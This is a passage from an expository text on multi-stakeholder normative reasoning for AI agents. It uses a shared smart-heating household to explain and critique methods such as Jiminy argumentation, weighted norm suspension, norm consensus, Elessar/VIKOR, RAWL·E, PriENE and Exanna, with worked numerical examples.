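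Here is how this might look for heating, with invented profiles. The distances add up the gaps on the three values.

| | Health | Comfort | Thrift | Distance from limit | Distance from promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night limit | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | | |
| Promise | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | | |
| Ana | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| Ben | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Cleo | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.10 |

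Ana's profile is closer to the promise, and Ben's and Cleo's are closer to the limit. The controller has a prediction for each person but still needs an aggregation rule to reach a decision for the household. A majority vote would release Ben and Cleo from a promise they made to Ana.

To test the method, Kayal and colleagues recruited 400 people online in English-speaking countries and excluded four who didn't comply with the study's rules. Each of the remaining 396 played either a parent or an eight-year-old child in eight short scenarios, which they had to solve by writing location-sharing requests. The scenarios came in pairs designed to produce conflicting requests, and 1,067 conflicts arose. For each conflict, the participant moved a slider to show which request they preferred.

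Participants preferred the later request 65.5% of the time. They also tended to prefer requests that required sharing over requests that forbade it. The researchers then compared statistical models that used different information. Every model allowed for differences between participants.

| Information used | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Order of the requests | 68.4% |
| Order and value profiles | 75.1% |
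| Order and whether the request required or forbade sharing | 77.6% |
| All of these | 77.9% |

Adding five values for every person and every request to a model that already included the order and type of the requests improved its predictions by only 0.3 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant, but it seems too small to justify asking people to fill in pie charts about their values. Kayal and colleagues also found that the average participant's view of what a request promotes predicted choices about as well as the person's own view. A household could therefore use one shared profile for each agreement instead of asking every member what it promotes.

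The preference for later requests might not carry over to heating. Participants in the study wrote the two requests one after the other, whereas the housemates made their agreements a month apart and for different reasons. The later request also always appeared on the right of the slider, which the researchers acknowledge could have biased the result.

A bigger difference is that both requests in each pair came from the same person, as Paul's did. Kayal and colleagues chose this set-up because it was simple, and they expect conflicts between different people's requests to depend also on the relationship between those people, including who has authority. Ana's case is a conflict between different people. A good prediction wouldn't settle it either, because preferring to keep the limit doesn't release Cleo from the promise.

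### Turning norms into arguments

Another approach is to check whether the reasons behind each norm survive objections. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes an adviser for software agents that does this. Each stakeholder supplies norms in advance. The adviser combines them with the facts of the situation to build arguments, then works out which arguments attack which. It can accept an argument only if it rejects every argument that attacks it, and it can reject an argument only if it accepts one that attacks it. A set of arguments that can be accepted together under these rules is called an extension.

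Their example is a smart home whose sensors detect marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. It has five arguments to consider:

- **Parents:** smoking is bad behaviour, so the house should tell the parents, and once they know it shouldn't call the police.
- **Law:** a minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law, so the house should call the police.
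- **Manufacturer:** the company should do right by its customers, so the house shouldn't report them unless the law requires it.
- **Teenager:** if the marijuana is for medical use, smoking it doesn't count as illegal.
- **Sensors:** the use is recreational.

The sensors' argument defeats the teenager's, and nothing attacks the sensors' argument. The legal argument conflicts with the parents' and the manufacturer's. This leaves two extensions, both containing the sensors' argument. One also contains the legal argument, and the other contains the parents' and the manufacturer's.

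The software chooses between them by comparing the values behind each set, using a ranking that puts legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the good of consumers and health. Liao and her co-authors try two ways of extending that ranking from single values to sets of values. One favours calling the police, and the other leaves the two sets tied. The paper then explains the decision to call the police.

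It is alarming for a house to do that to its residents, but the arguments alone didn't require it. They narrowed the choice to two sets, and a ranking that somebody had supplied in advance determined which one was chosen. The paper takes this ranking as given and acknowledges that deciding on one remains a challenge.

The 2023 version replaces the ranking of values with four stages, and the software moves to the next stage only if a dilemma remains.

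1. It works out what each stakeholder's own norms recommend and checks whether the recommendations clash.
2. It puts everyone's arguments together, so that one stakeholder's argument can defeat another's.
3. It puts everyone's norms together, so that norms from different stakeholders can combine into new arguments.
4. It applies rules about whose norms take priority in the situation at hand.

In this example, a smart speaker picks up signs of a serious danger to the public. Under the manufacturer's norms, being registered in Norway counts as doing business legally there. Under the law's norms, doing business legally in Norway requires compliance with the GDPR, the European data protection law. Neither set of norms produces an argument about the GDPR on its own, but together they produce one at the third stage. In this case the new argument makes matters worse, because it conflicts with the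 manufacturer's norm of collecting data without permission when there is a danger. The speaker can't decide between three sets of obligations.

Liao and colleagues then change one norm. If the law instead permits companies that do business legally in Norway not to protect users' privacy, the third stage resolves everything, and the speaker should comply with the law and report the threat. This works because the system treats permissions as exceptions, which override obligations.

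In Ana's home, the night limit and the promise each yield one argument, and the two attack each other. The first two stages therefore leave two extensions, one for 19 °C and one for 21 °C. Suppose Cleo's copy of the house rules permits going over the limit for a medical need, and Ana has supplied a doctor's letter stating that bronchitis counts as one. At the third stage, the rule and the letter combine into a permission to go above 19 °C. This permission defeats the argument from the limit, so the controller chooses 21 °C. If instead the promise applied only when Ana was at home, the fact that she was spending the night at her sister's would defeat the argument for 21 °C, leaving 19 °C.

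Without such a permission or fact, the controller would reach the fourth stage. The household might have a rule that Ana's norms take priority when someone is ill, and Cleo's when someone is behind on the rent. If both are true tonight, even this stage may not produce an agreement. A short version of the paper, *The Jiminy Advisor: an extended abstract*, suggests that designers specify a final default for dilemmas that persist. For heating, a sensible default might be to keep the room at the temperature safer for the person who is ill and ask the household in the morning.

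The main advantage of this approach is that the controller can give reasons for its decisions. Cleo could learn that the room is at 21 °C because Cleo's own rules allow for medical needs, and could challenge the doctor's letter if it were three years old. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) also describes argumentation as a way to make an agent's decisions easier to explain. The drawback is that someone has to write the norms beforehand and anticipate which situations will matter. Three housemates could do that for heating, though perhaps not for everything in the home.

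### When the controller isn't sure of the facts

So far the controller has known that Ana is ill, but in practice it might only have detected some coughing. Kasenberg and Scheutz developed a method for cases like this, in which an agent knows the probabilities of possible outcomes but not which one will occur.

They give each norm a weight. At every step the agent may suspend a norm, at a cost equal to its weight. It looks for the course of action with the lowest expected value of

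total cost = Σ γᵗ × (weights of the norms suspended at step t),

where γ is a number just below 1 that makes later violations count for slightly less. The agent therefore tends to suspend the least important norms for the shortest time.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with γ at 0.99 and these norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep the rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't interrupt people who are talking | 5 |
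| Avoid damage to the robot | 200 |
| Don't let a person get hurt | 40,000 |

In one scenario, there is broken glass in a room, and a person elsewhere has a one-in-eight chance of walking in at each time step. Leaving the glass for one time step has an expected cost of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Vacuuming it up damages the robot but has a cost of only 200, so the robot vacuums it up.

In another scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone and has an 80% chance of still being on it when the robot arrives. The warning has an expected penalty of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. Leaving the glass on the floor for good adds 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

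This second result depends heavily on γ. At 0.995, a permanent mess carries a penalty of 200 and the total rises to 203.98, so vacuuming becomes the option with the lower penalty. Few people would have a view on whether γ should be 0.99 or 0.995, but the choice determines whether the broken glass stays on the floor. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future violations should count for less.

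In the heating example, suppose breaking the promise has a weight of 10 per hour and breaking the night limit has a weight of 2 per hour. Based on the coughing, the controller estimates a 30% chance that Ana is ill.

| Setpoint | Expected cost per hour |
|---|---|
| 19 °C | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| 20 °C | 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5 |
| 21 °C | 2 |

The controller heats to 21 °C, as it would whenever the chance of illness was above 20%. Below that, it would hold 19 °C. The compromise of 20 °C is the worst choice because the method counts a norm as either kept or broken. That seems wrong for a sick person, who would surely prefer 20 °C to 19 °C. To account for that preference, the controller would need to treat Ana's health as a value to maximise as well as the subject of a promise.

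It would also be easier to ask Ana whether she is ill. The calculation is most useful when she is asleep or asking her would be a burden. The method requires the weights in advance and full knowledge of the probabilities. Its computing time also grows exponentially with the number of norms, so two house rules are manageable but thirty might not be.

### Norms for a group that keeps changing

All these methods start from norms that already exist. Serramia, Criado and Luck (2024), in *Multi-user Norm Consensus*, instead generate norms from the preferences of whoever is present. They imagine people approaching a shared device, perhaps a robot in a nursing home's common room, while their phones send it their preferences. The device works out what they all agree on and follows that.

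In one worked example, three colleagues use a meeting room with a smart assistant. One approves of the assistant sharing files but not voice recordings, another approves of it sharing files, and the third approves of sharing as long as the assistant notifies them. The resulting norm permits the assistant to share files other than voice recordings if it notifies everyone.

The software treats approval of something general as approval of its special cases, except where the same person has objected. It then looks for combinations of conditions that everyone approves and nobody opposes. From these it builds the smallest set of norms that covers every point of agreement. In tests on 4,200 artificial problems, each with five users and 100 possible conditions, an ordinary 2018 laptop took an average of 0.04 seconds to find each agreement, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle at home.

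The housemates could use this method to revise their night limit. Ben approves of heating above 19 °C at any time, Ana approves when anyone is ill, and Cleo approves if the other two pay for the extra gas. All three therefore agree to allow more heat when someone is ill and Ana and Ben pay. This addresses Cleo's objection better than either original agreement. But it only permits the extra heat, so the duty to heat Ana's room would still have to come from the promise. Serramia and colleagues leave out obligations because people can find an action appropriate without thinking that anyone must do it.

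Now the friend comes to stay on the sofa and objects to sleeping in a room above 19 °C. On those nights there is no consensus, and Serramia and colleagues leave such cases without a norm. The controller then falls back on a default, which Sileno and Zurek describe. It can still heat the room if it may do anything that no norm forbids, but the friend has a veto if it may do only what a norm permits or requires. Serramia and colleagues note that a designer could require agreement from a certain number of people instead of everyone. That would remove the friend's veto and could also remove Ana's.

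In a home, a rule that counts only the people present can also leave out someone who pays. If Cleo is out until eight, Ana and Ben could agree at six to heat the home to 23 °C, and Cleo would still owe a share of the bill. For heating, the rule should count everyone who pays.

### If the stronger party wrote the norm

An obvious objection is that following an unfair norm can itself be unfair. Cleo and two former housemates first agreed on a night limit, and Ana and Ben accepted it when they moved in. They may have done so freely or because they needed the room. They helped raise the limit to 19 °C in November, but they were bargaining over an existing rule. A controller that enforces the limit exactly could be enforcing an advantage that Cleo gained by arriving first.

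The methods described above mostly leave this problem unsolved. Ranking norms by authority favours the stronger party by design. Ranking them by date favours whoever can still edit the rules, who in this home may be the account holder. Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot needs weights for its norms, and the person who chooses them can make any norm take priority.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge the objection, arguing that if one stakeholder alone defined what counts as moral, the system would serve that stakeholder and neglect the others. In their design, stakeholders can inspect each other's norms, and the priority rules at the fourth stage are meant to counter any bias in those norms. But someone has to write the priority rules too, and the 2023 paper assumes that they already exist. According to the 2019 paper, a user who enters norms last, after seeing everyone else's, can also gain an advantage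 by tailoring them to win. The housemates could avoid that by submitting their norms at the same time.

Requiring consensus gives more protection, since nobody can impose a new norm on Ana without her approval. But Ana also can't get a norm changed without Cleo's approval, so if the existing norms favour Cleo, Cleo can keep them in place by refusing any change.

Sileno and Zurek separate following a norm from endorsing it. The distinction matters here because whether Ana keeps to the limit can be checked in the controller's log, but whether she accepts it can't. To measure endorsement, they suggest comparing what a norm requires with the minimum that a person would accept on each value. A requirement is "strongly acceptable" to someone if it meets all of their minimums, "strongly unacceptable" if it meets none, and "weakly acceptable" otherwise. Suppose the night limit saved Ana enough money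 but left her too cold to stay well. It would count as weakly acceptable to her, which is too generous because saving a few euros doesn't make up for a rule that makes her ill. For health, at least, falling below the minimum should be enough reason to reconsider the norm.

They also acknowledge that majority voting tends to suppress minority voices, and that hearing everyone may not be enough to correct an imbalance of power. Where someone is vulnerable, they draw on care ethics, which they say requires specific protections in the group's norms. They leave the details to later work. The promise to Ana is one such protection.

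The objection doesn't show that a controller should ignore norms it considers unfair. New York's heating rule also comes from a stronger party, the city, but it protects tenants from landlords, so who made a norm is a poor guide to whether it is fair. Cleo may also have planned a tight budget around the night limit, and would have good reason to complain if the software dropped the limit without asking. A controller that overruled any agreement it judged unfair would have more power than anyone in the home.

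It makes more sense for the people in the home to keep control of the norms. Singh's *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* uses "governance" for a system that its stakeholders run themselves, as peers, rather than one managed from above. Ana, Ben and Cleo could do this simply by letting every house rule lapse when someone moves in. The night limit would then have ended the day Ana arrived, and Cleo would have had to persuade two new housemates to agree to it.

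## Simulated agents that weigh several people's values

Testing a heating rule on a real household takes a winter, and someone may be cold throughout. A simulation can apply the same rule to thousands of decisions and compare it with other rules for exactly the same people. But the simulated people have only the reactions that researchers specify for them. Most simulations of agents that weigh several people's values are also about other matters, such as sharing a location, gathering berries or wearing a mask, although one is about heating.

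### How Elessar chooses an action

In Sileno and Zurek's architecture, norms limit what an agent may do. An Elessar agent instead scores each action on each value of each person the action affects, taking into account whether the action breaks a norm and what sanction might follow. The agent can therefore break a norm if the other scores are good enough.

Ajmeri and colleagues explain the method with an imaginary phone app that decides who can see its user's location. Frank, a student, meets his uncle Harold in Times Square. Frank has promised his mother, Grace, that she will always know where he is when he is away from home. He also enjoys the attention he gets from posting his location. Harold cares a great deal about privacy and has forbidden Frank to share Harold's whereabouts publicly. The app can share the location with everyone, with common friends, or only with Grace.

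The agent chooses with VIKOR, an existing method for decisions that involve several criteria:

1. It scores each option on each value, separately for Frank and Harold. Each value also has a weight that reflects how much it matters to that person.
2. For each value, it finds the best and worst scores among the options.
3. It turns each score into a weighted shortfall, weight × (best − score) / (best − worst). If all the options score the same on a value, the shortfall is zero.
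4. It adds up an option's shortfalls to get S, and takes the largest single shortfall as R.
5. It combines the two into

Q = k × (S − S_min)/(S_max − S_min) + (1 − k) × (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min),

where S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest S among the options, and likewise for R. The designer sets k between 0 and 1. At 1 only the total counts, and at 0 only the largest shortfall.

6. It ranks the options by S, by R and by Q. Lower is better on all three.
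7. It picks the option with the lowest Q if that option beats the runner-up by a margin h, or if it also comes first on S and R. Otherwise it may pick any option whose Q is within h of the lowest.

In the example, Frank's pleasure and recognition each have a weight of 2, his security has a weight of 1, and Harold's privacy has a weight of 4. The options score the same on all other values. The table shows the weighted shortfalls and the results with k at 0.5.

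| Share with | Frank's pleasure | Frank's recognition | Frank's security | Harold's privacy | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Only Grace | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

Sharing with everyone has the smallest total shortfall, but Harold loses all his privacy. Sharing only with Grace has the lowest Q, so the app does that. This also keeps Frank's promise and respects Harold's prohibition.

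Ajmeri and colleagues report only the result for k = 0.5, but their figures also determine the result for other values of k. Q is 1 − k for sharing with everyone and k/3 for sharing only with Grace. The two are equal at k = 0.75, and above that the app shares Harold's location with everyone. The result also depends on the margin h. At k = 0.5 the two best options are 0.33 apart, so if h were 0.4 the agent could choose either. Someone has to set k and h, and neither Frank nor Harold is likely to have a view on them.

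### Losses spread over several values

R is the worst loss on a single value, whereas maximin usually concerns the worst loss for a single person. Ajmeri and colleagues don't add up the shortfalls by person, but doing so gives a different result.

| Share with | Frank's total loss | Harold's total loss | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Common friends | 2 | 4 | 4 |
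| Only Grace | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Elessar picks sharing only with Grace. A maximin rule applied to persons would reject that option because it gives one person the largest loss. The rule would also reject it if we compared what the two people end up with instead of what they lose. If the app shares with everyone, the weighted scores add up to 5 for Frank and 1.5 for Harold. If it tells only Grace, they add up to 0.5 for Frank and 7.5 for Harold. The paper presents the method as following Rawls's maximin, but in its own example the agent chooses the option that is worst for the worst-off person.

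This happens because Frank's loss is spread over three values, none of which falls short by more than 2, while Harold's is all in one. The result depends on how finely the designer divides up the values. Suppose the list had separate entries for Harold's privacy from friends and his privacy from strangers, with a weight of 2 each and the same scores as before. R would then be 2 for every option, so the choice would depend only on S, and the app would share with everyone even though Harold's wishes hadn't changed.

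R counts only the largest single loss, which could be a problem for Ana. Suppose she loses 3 on health and 2 on comfort at 17 °C, while Cleo loses 4 on thrift at 22 °C. R is 3 for the cold room and 4 for the warm one, so the cold room ranks better, even though Ana loses 5 in total there. Illness tends to affect several things a person cares about at once, so R can understate its harm.

An obvious fix is to treat each person's total as one criterion, so that R becomes the loss of whoever loses most. The designer would still have to make Frank's points comparable with Harold's. If the designer rescales each person's scores to run from 0 to 1, sharing with everyone gives Frank 1 and Harold 0, and telling only Grace does the reverse. VIKOR then ranks the two options equally. That seems to describe the case fairly, since under either option one man gets his best outcome and the other gets his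 worst.

### Results from 580 simulated users

To base the simulation partly on real preferences, Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed 58 university students, 81% of them men. The students said how comfortable they were with sharing personal information, then chose who should see their location when they were with different companions in eight situations, including a graduation ceremony, a night hike, a hurricane and a visit to a drug rehabilitation centre. The researchers created 580 agents, ten for each student, and linked them in a network of friends, relatives, co-workers and strangers. They ran the simulation three times for each strategy, and in each run the agents moved between the eight places for 2,000 steps.

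They compared Elessar with three simpler strategies. The first followed only the primary user's preferences, which is how location sharing works on social networks. The second chose the most restrictive policy under consideration, and the third chose the policy most of the people involved preferred. They calculated each person's experience as the weighted sum of how well the chosen policy served each of that person's values.

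| Strategy | Mean experience | Best individual experience | Worst individual experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | 3.071 | −0.568 |
| Primary user only | 1.226 | 3.013 | −1.138 |
| Most restrictive | 1.065 | 3.069 | −1.554 |
| Majority | 1.276 | 3.075 | −1.154 |

Compared with majority choice, Elessar raised the mean experience by about 2% and halved the worst loss. The paper calls the effects large, but it measures them against the spread of the baseline's results. Averages over hundreds of agents vary little, so even a small difference between them can count as large by that standard. In practice, the gain in the mean is small and the improvement in the worst experience is large.

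The most restrictive strategy did worst on both the mean and the worst experience, even though its purpose was to avoid harm. One likely reason is that withholding a location can also hurt people. A respondent in the paper wanted to share their location with everyone during a hurricane. A heating controller that always chose the lowest requested temperature would also seem cautious, but it would leave Ana at 16 °C.

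The researchers then changed the mix of attitudes. In societies made up mostly of privacy-cautious or privacy-conscientious people, Elessar again had the highest mean and the best worst case. In a society mostly of people who were casual about privacy, majority choice had a slightly higher mean (1.387 against 1.383), but Elessar still had the better worst case (−0.667 against −0.921). The paper's closing discussion places this exception in the cautious society, but its table shows it in the casual one. The result is roughly what one would expect, since most people get what they want from a majority vote when they want the same thing, and protecting the few who disagree leaves the others slightly worse off.

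### A simulation of shared heating

Woodgate's 2023 smart-heating simulation resembles Ana's home more closely than Elessar, where every person has their own agent. In Woodgate's simulation, the agents submit their preferences at each time step to one decision-making module, which applies an ethical principle to decide for everybody. The agents do no reasoning of their own, so the module does much the same job as a household's heating controller.

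The simulation tracks health, wealth and the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person in a large group has everything. Take the benefits that Ana, Ben and Cleo got from three settings in an earlier example:

| Setting | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 °C | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.32 |
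| 20 °C | 6 | 8 | 4 | 0.15 |
| Heating off | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Like a rule based only on equality, this measure favours turning the heating off, so it makes sense to record health and wealth as well.

Woodgate reports two preliminary findings, without figures. Maximin was the best principle for maximising payoffs, and egalitarianism was the best for distributing resources evenly. The egalitarian result is nearly true by definition, since a rule that aims at equality should do well on a measure of equality. The maximin result is more surprising, because maximin doesn't aim at a high total. One possible explanation is that benefits build up over time. If the controller keeps Ana well in November, she can benefit from a warm room in December instead of being ill. But Woodgate doesn't give the temperatures, the payoffs or the number of agents, or say whether a utilitarian rule was among those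 compared, so this explanation can't be checked against the paper.

Woodgate concludes that the most appropriate principle may depend on the measure, and suggests that agents could learn which principle to apply in a given situation. It would still be unclear who decides what counts as success. If Ben, as account holder, told the controller to learn whichever principle produced the fewest complaints, it might choose one that suits the person who complains most.

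### Learning to help whoever is worst off

An agent that learned from the household's past settings would treat Ben's habits as everyone's. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) warn that agents which learn from existing behaviour without evaluating it may perpetuate unethical norms. Their method, RAWL·E, gives each agent an incentive to help the worst-off.

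They tested it with four agents that gather berries on a grid. The agents lose health over time, regain some by eating, and can throw berries to one another. In one version, each agent has its own allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others. In the other, tall agents can reach only the berries in trees, and short agents can reach only those on the ground.

The agents learn by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by numerical rewards. After each action, a RAWL·E agent compares the group's lowest well-being with what it was before. It adds 0.4 to its reward if the action raised that minimum, and subtracts 0.4 if it could have raised the minimum but did something else. Otherwise it leaves the reward unchanged. The agents also record their habits as if-then rules, and a habit becomes a norm once 90% of them share it, which means all of them when four are alive.

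One norm that emerged was that an agent in good health with a moderate supply of berries throws one if its neighbour is doing badly. A baseline group without the extra reward also developed norms of throwing berries, but used them less. These are the averages over 2,000 runs of the allotment version, where well-being is an estimate of how many days an agent has left to live:

| | Baseline | RAWL·E |
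|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (Gini) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Length of run, out of 50 steps | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The difference in the fewest berries eaten was not statistically significant. The increase in survival time was statistically significant but negligible in size. Well-being improved substantially. The other version gave similar but smaller improvements.

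Much of this follows from the rewards. A baseline agent earns 1.0 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one. A RAWL·E agent earns 0.8 for eating and 0.9 for a throw that helps the worst-off agent, so we'd expect it to throw more. Woodgate and colleagues lowered the reward for eating so that RAWL·E agents wouldn't simply collect more reward overall. That was a reasonable precaution, but it also made eating less attractive compared with throwing, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from maximin and how much from the lower reward. Running the baseline with 0.8 for eating would help to separate the two.

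The rise in total well-being is more informative, because the ethics module rewards only improvements in the minimum. Helping the worst-off agent seems to have made the whole group better off, which agrees with what Woodgate reported for heating.

The published settings also don't seem to match the results. The agents start with 5 units of health and lose 0.01 at each step, so after 50 steps they should still have at least 4.5. Yet the average run ended before step 50, which can happen only if all the agents died. Either they lose health in some way the paper doesn't mention or the results come from other settings. The code is public, so readers could check which explanation is right.

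Berries are also easier to share than heat, because an agent can give a berry to whoever needs it most and keep the rest. The closest equivalent in the household would be helping to pay Cleo's share of the bill.

### Following several principles at once

Each principle on its own has faults that another might correct. In *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) tried combining several principles in one agent, a method they call PriENE.

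A PriENE agent pursues its own reward (egoism). After each action, it also checks whether the group's total well-being rose (utilitarianism), whether the lowest individual well-being rose (maximin), and whether people's well-being moved closer to the average (egalitarianism). Each check gives a positive, negative or neutral signal, and the agent adds the mean of the three signals to its reward.

With the household's benefits from the earlier table, and each signal worth 1, a controller would judge two changes like this:

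| Change | Total | Lowest | Equality | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From off to 20 °C | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1/3 |
| From 20 to 22 °C | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1/3 |

The controller would learn to turn the heating on and stop at 20 °C, which is sensible. Woodgate and Ajmeri mention other ways of combining the signals. If one negative signal were enough to make the combined signal negative, the controller would learn to leave the heating off, because turning it on makes the three less equal. In this example, taking the most common signal would lead to the same choices as taking the mean.

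The signals record only the direction of a change, not its size. If a new setting lifted Ana out of danger but made Ben and Cleo slightly worse off, and left the total slightly lower, PriENE would give the small loss and the large gain equal weight. Ignoring size avoids some awkward questions about units, but it discards information a household would want to use.

Woodgate and Ajmeri compared societies of PriENE agents with societies that used one principle each. The agents again gathered berries, this time with each able to collect only one colour, and some colours more plentiful than others. The preliminary results are averages over 1,000 runs of up to 200 steps:

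| Society | Inequality (Gini) | Fewest berries | Total berries | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 | 95.08 |
| Utilitarian | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 | 100.55 |
| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 | 106.20 |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 | 94.83 |
| PriENE | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 | 106.85 |

PriENE did well on every measure, and had the lowest inequality and the longest runs. None of the three single-principle societies came first on its own measure. The maximin agents collected slightly more berries in total than the utilitarian agents. The worst-off agents fared much better in the egalitarian society than in the maximin one, and PriENE was slightly more equal than the egalitarian society.

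This is evidence that writing a principle into an agent's rewards does not guarantee the intended outcome. Each agent here chooses for itself, so the group's outcome depends on all of their choices. A controller that sets one temperature for three people has more direct control, so the gap between the intended and actual outcomes may be smaller. A gap could still appear over a winter if the temperature each night affects people's health the next day.

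PriENE's results differ only slightly from those of its closest rivals, and the short paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs. It is therefore too early to say whether combining principles or maximin does better on the total.

A more recent proposal combines the wishes of different parties instead of different principles. *Fair Agents* (2026) describes a framework for personalised services such as tourism, in which at least one language-model agent represents each stakeholder. Each agent proposes a list of options, with any reasons it has, and a voting rule combines the lists. The agents can't see each other's preference models. In Ana's home, Ana's agent could argue for 23 °C without showing Ana's medical history to Cleo's agent. The framework is still conceptual, and it needs one of the aggregation rules whose faults have already been discussed.

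### Agents that give reasons

If a controller doesn't do what someone expects, giving a good reason may make its decision easier to accept. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, studied which reasons an agent should give. In their example, Bella isn't wearing a mask at the office during a pandemic because the office is safe and masks give her eczema. Her colleague Alice cares about health, so Bella can explain that the office is safe without mentioning her eczema.

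Their agents, called Exanna, do something similar. An agent learns if-then rules from experience and uses them to choose an action. To explain the action, it takes the conditions of the rules that led to it and deletes any private fact unrelated to its own values or the other agent's. It gives what remains as its reason. The other agent adds the new information to its beliefs, works out what it would have done, and accepts the reason if it would have done the same.

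Tzeng and colleagues simulated 200 agents who moved between homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital, and decided at each meeting whether to wear a mask. Half the agents valued only health, and the other half valued only freedom. In one comparison society, the agents shared all the information they had about their situation, and in another they shared the whole rule behind their action.

| | Share everything | Share the rule | Exanna |
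|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reasons accepted | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Social experience, from −3 to 3 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Share of private information kept back | 0 | about 0 | 0.25 |
| Departure from the agent's own goal | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Exanna agents kept back a quarter of their private information and still did slightly better at getting their reasons accepted. So an explanation needn't contain everything. But an increase from 58 to 60% is small, and two in five reasons still failed. Some of the improvement in social experience probably came from changed behaviour as well as better explanations. Exanna agents received more disapproval than the others at first and then learned to depart from their own goals. (The difference in departures was statistically significant only against the society that shared rules.)

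The rule for what to keep private might not suit a household. Suppose an agent acting for Ana turns the heating up to 21 °C because she has bronchitis, and must explain the change to Cleo. Ana cares about health more than anything, so the bronchitis relates to one of her values and the agent would disclose it. The people most concerned about their health would thus have the least medical privacy. Tzeng and colleagues suggest that future agents should consider how much a person stands to lose by revealing something, which would address this problem.

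Choosing reasons to suit the listener also carries a risk that the simulation doesn't include, since its agents meet in pairs and never compare explanations. The controller might tell Cleo that gas is cheap tonight and tell Ben that the room was below his usual temperature. Even if both are true, Cleo and Ben may stop believing the controller's explanations if they talk and discover that the actual reason was Ana's illness. Saying "one of you has a health need tonight" would reveal the kind of reason and keep the diagnosis private, although in a household of three they could probably guess who it was.

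The agents in the simulation also know which values the others hold, which a heating controller would first have to learn.

### What these simulations can't show

In all of these studies the designers assigned the benefits, and small changes to them can alter the result. If Ajmeri and colleagues had given Harold's privacy a weight of 3 instead of 4, sharing with everyone and sharing only with Grace would have tied at 0.50. Their survey shows which policies the students preferred, but the researchers chose how much weight to give each preference, and the survey answers can't establish whether 3 or 4 is correct.

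The simulated people are also honest, and the agents know exactly what those people want. In practice, someone who understood VIKOR could exploit it by exaggerating. If Frank claimed a weight of 5 for pleasure instead of 2, sharing with everyone would come first on both S and R, and Harold would lose. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones and suggest sanctions as one remedy. But their experiment didn't include exaggeration, so it doesn't show whether Elessar would still protect the worst-off if people could gain by lying.

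Designers of these simulations also tend to measure success by the kind of fairness they built in. An example in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. Three agents share a choice between two options. Two get a reward of 1 from the first option and 0 from the second, and the third gets the reverse. In the household, Ana and Ben might want warm evenings while Cleo wants cool ones.

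| Policy | Warm evenings | Ana and Ben, each | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | All | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Least inequality | Half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 1/2 |
| Equal say | Two-thirds | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 2/3 |

Under the last policy, each person controls a third of the evenings. Each policy is the best by its own standard, and more simulation runs wouldn't show which standard to use. Elessar had the best worst case in the Elessar experiment, which is partly to be expected from a method designed to limit large losses. The method could still have failed, because R concerns single values and the experiment scored whole people. But a household that cared more about everyone having an equal say would learn little from the result.

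Elessar's data also concern privacy, and the results might not carry over to heating for several reasons. Sharing a location costs nothing, so nobody in the survey had to weigh a preference against a bill. The app chooses among four policies for whoever is present, whereas a heating controller chooses along a scale for the same three people every night. Someone whose preference is overridden in Times Square will soon meet other companions, but Ana will still be living with Ben and Cleo. The survey asked 58 students about hurricanes and night hikes, so it provides no evidence of how much a cold room harms someone with a bad chest.

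In a 2025 overview, Woodgate acknowledges that the berry simulations are abstract and lists more realistic settings as future work. Better measures of norms would also help. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) point out that existing measures focus on compliance and the resources needed for enforcement, so these measures can't distinguish people who agree with a norm from people who fear the consequences of breaking it. They propose recording how fair and how burdensome people find a norm, and watching for repeated violations, since a single one may mean nothing.

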